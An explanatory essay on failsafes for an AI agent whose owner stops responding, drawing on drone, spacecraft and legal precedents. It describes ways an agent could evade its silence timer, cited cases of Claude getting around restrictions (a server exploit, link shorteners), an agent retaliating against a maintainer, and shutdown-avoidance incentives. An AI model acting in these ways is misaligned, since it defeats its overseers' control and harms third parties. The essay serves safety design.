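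Vanlightly's *Remediation* asks whether an agent's logs contain enough information for a person to repair its mistakes by hand. It notes that reversing the agent's actions may not be enough, and recommends read-only backups, since otherwise there may be nothing left to restore. The log should also be stored where the agent can't edit it.

The agent shouldn't resume everything as soon as the owner writes "I'm back". The bookkeeper may have paid four of the 21 held invoices on Monday. If the agent then paid all 21, those four suppliers would get their money twice. The owner should agree on a new plan first, as the remote pilot of a freighter should when its link returns.

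### A final stop

The satellite Galaxy 15 went on transmitting for months after it stopped responding to commands. An agent whose owner never returns could likewise keep paying rent on an empty shop until the account ran out of money. The agent in the example therefore loses its access to the bank and the database after 30 days, and its program ends.

Stopping an agent is much less drastic than ending a drone's flight. If the firm keeps the log and the data, someone can restart the agent later and lose little except time. A designer can therefore tolerate far more false alarms at the final step than ArduPilot's developers could when their software deliberately crashed aircraft. Agents that run something people depend on, such as the heating in a block of flats, are an exception, and someone must be ready to take over from them before they stop.

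Agents can also start other agents, which may keep running after the first one ends. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports the legal scholar Kolt's concern that each sub-agent may have to be stopped separately, and that stopping them may cause large losses when a lot depends on their work. It proposes contracts and software under which revoking one agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. This requires little or no cooperation from the agent. But someone has to revoke the authority, and here the person entitled to do so is missing, so the timer has to do it for her.

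*dead switches as ai safety tools* goes further and proposes automatic stops as a safeguard against dangerous AI systems, modeled on devices that act when their human operators become incapacitated. A reader objected that anyone who could guarantee the conditions such a switch needs would probably have solved the alignment problem already. The objection is serious for a very capable system that might copy itself elsewhere, but weaker for an invoice agent, because the bank can refuse its payments wherever the program runs.

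### No battery and no home

A drone that loses its link can wait only as long as its battery lasts. DroneUp had its outbound drones hold above the delivery point after losing the pilot's control station, until a low battery forced the next step. An AI agent can wait or work for as long as someone pays for the computing, so its designer has to set a limit, either an end date or a spending cap. Spending caps also need strict enforcement. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets.

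An agent also has no take-off point to return to. Money that has left the firm's account doesn't come back when the agent stops, and a restored database would lack every order that arrived since the backup. Stopping where it is can also harm people. If the agent pays wages, a pause would hurt staff who did not cause it, which is why wages are on the short list. Designers of craft can often find one safe state for most failures, but an agent's safest state depends on the task, so someone has to choose one for each task.

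### Silence may mean nothing

Spacecraft controllers send commands on a schedule, so a missed command suggests that something is wrong. An agent's owner is often silent because everything is going well, and she may also be on holiday. The best remedy is to lengthen the timer before she goes away, as spacecraft teams do before a planned loss of contact. If she tells the agent that she will be away for two weeks, it can continue its ordinary work and start counting on the day she is due back. She will sometimes forget to tell it, so the agent's early responses to silence have to be mild.

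If she has died, the agent needs to know whose instructions to follow. At common law, an agent's authority generally ends when the principal dies, although how far that law applies to a program is unsettled. If the garden firm is a company, the company is the principal and continues to exist after her death, but someone has to appoint a new person to instruct the agent. If she traded in her own name, her executor may need weeks to obtain the legal papers. Meanwhile, her brother, her business partner and a stranger with a convincing letterhead could all write to the agent and claim to be in charge.

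An agent is badly placed to judge between people who claim to be its owner's successor, much as ISEE-3 was to judge between those who contacted it. The owner can settle this in advance by naming a successor in writing and giving that person a separate key. The key might work only after the owner has been silent for 14 days, so that the successor can't take over when the owner is just away for a long weekend. Without a named successor, the agent should keep to its default and pass every claim to the bookkeeper.

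### The search can disturb other people

Cassini tried to restore contact with Earth by switching its own radios and antennas, which disturbed no one, but an agent searching for its owner has to contact people. It might write to her sister, ask her customers whether they have seen her, or post a public appeal. These people haven't agreed to take part, and the messages would reveal that nobody is watching a firm with money in the bank.

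Agents already affect people whom their users never meant to involve. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between users and agents, describes a coding agent whose contribution to a software project was rejected because an AI had written it. The agent looked up information about the maintainer who rejected it and published a post accusing him of discrimination. This agent was retaliating, but one searching for a missing owner could also find a person's details and use them without asking.

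The owner can avoid most of this by writing down whom the agent may contact, in what order, and what it may tell them. Everyone on the list should have agreed beforehand. If the list runs out, the agent waits. The drawback is that an owner who is lying injured at home might be found sooner by an agent that called everyone. She can add a neighbour or an emergency service to the list for that reason, but the agent shouldn't make that choice for her on day 3.

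### An agent can work around the trigger

Unlike a drone, whose failsafe starts when a number crosses a limit, an AI agent may have plans that depend on keeping its failsafe from starting. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that many goals give an AI system a reason to avoid being turned off, and quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can’t fetch the coffee if you’re dead". If the firm's agent has the goal of paying every invoice on time, the five-day step conflicts with that goal. The agent could treat the scheduled Monday message as a genuine instruction, or persuade the bookkeeper to log in as the owner. It could also pay all of next month's invoices on day 4, before the step begins, without breaking any rule about what to do afterward.

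The best recent evidence about restrictions comes from the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases it found into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee.
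- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of the tool it used to fetch web pages.

In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These cases show that a capable model sometimes treats a barrier as a problem to solve, and a silence timer is that kind of barrier. An owner who has gone away is also unlikely to notice quickly if an agent gets around it. The cases do not show that Claude usually evades restrictions, because Anthropic was collecting unintended actions and would not have included occasions when Claude met a restriction and stopped. None of the four groups includes a case where a principal had gone missing.

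Some researchers hope to train agents that lack this motive. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a 30-day run with 100 invoices paid to a 30-day run with 80, but it would have no preference between either of them and a run that ends on day 5. Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, an agent like this ignores how likely it is to run for a longer or shorter time when it chooses what to do, so it would have no reason to spend effort on stopping the timer from expiring. The proof applies only to agents that meet the conditions, and developers would still have to train a model that reliably does.

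Conitzer discusses a more unusual proposal, to make being turned off the agent's primary goal. With a silence timer, this could backfire because the agent would have a reason to keep the owner's messages from resetting the timer.

### Enforcing the default outside the model

The simplest solution is to put the timer and the limits where the model can't change them. In the example, a small separate program could hold the firm's bank password and forward the agent's payments. It would record when the owner last logged in and gave an instruction. On day 5, it would refuse every payment that wasn't on her list, whatever the agent's reasons. A daily cap from the first day would limit the rush of early payments on day 4. The program would need no intelligence to do this, and it would work whatever the agent's attitude towards being stopped.

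Drones already work this way. One example is the system where a language model starts the mission but has no part in the low-battery response, and an older one is ArduPilot's second processor. Some AI developers do something comparable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that flags suspicious actions, in this case attempts to probe or escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* mentions NVIDIA's Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on and, according to NVIDIA, can isolate one within milliseconds.

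There is also evidence that instructions alone can fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found incidents in which users tried and failed to redirect an agent, and the behaviour ended only when someone acted from outside the conversation. It argues that as agents become more independent, control shifts towards setting limits before they start and stopping them afterwards. An absent owner can only set limits beforehand.

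An outside program, such as the one that holds the bank password, can count days and compare account numbers, but it can't tell whether a customer record is half-copied. If it cut off the database on day 5 while a record was being copied, it would cause the split that the owner wanted to avoid. It makes sense to enforce the firm limits outside the model, including those on money, deadlines and contacts, and to let the model wind down its work tidily within them. The outside program and its limits need testing too, because a fault in the program or a misplaced limit could still lock out an agent that is working properly.

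This also gets harder as systems grow. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can shut off a powerful AI system because it runs across many computers. It also reports that companies are experimenting with several layers of defence. Researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A garden firm's agent is much easier to stop, as long as it needs the firm's own accounts to do anything important.

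### The case for carrying on

Stopping can do damage. *Dead Man's Switches Are the Wrong Metaphor for AI Governance* (Kohlberg, 2026), a developer's essay, objects that people who call for kill switches assume a system is dangerous when it runs and safe when it is off. That assumption is too simple for the garden firm. If its agent stops, sixteen suppliers are waiting for their money by day 10, and some may refuse the next delivery. The owner bought the agent partly so that the firm could manage without her for a while.

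Google Cloud also wants disconnected agents to keep working, in a reduced mode that their designers have planned. In its example, an agent that loses its internet connection to a large AI model switches to a smaller one that runs locally. This replaces lost computing power, but an agent that has lost its principal still has the computing power it needs and is missing approval, which a spare model can't give.

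However, unsupervised work still contains mistakes that a supervisor would have caught. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability. Research is presumably harder than paying a familiar bill, so this is a reason for caution about new and difficult tasks more than about routine ones.

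A rough calculation suggests when an agent should keep paying invoices while its owner is out of contact. Suppose that holding an invoice until the owner returns costs the firm an average of $10 in fees and goodwill, and that a wrong payment loses $1,500. Paying is then worthwhile only if fewer than one payment in 150 is wrong. The monthly electricity bill, for the usual amount and to the usual account, should meet that standard easily. An invoice from a regular supplier that has just announced new bank details may not, because false changes of bank details are a common form of fraud. If the agent accepts false details and pays $1,500 to that account every week, the firm loses $15,000 over a ten-week absence.

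So the agent should continue with the kinds of work the owner has already approved, if it rarely makes mistakes and someone can correct them later. Larger decisions should wait. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman suggests that an AI should need a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, drawbacks and benefits rather than just click "okay", and the AI might even check their understanding with a short quiz. An owner in hospital can't give that kind of approval, and the agent shouldn't treat her lack of objection as approval.
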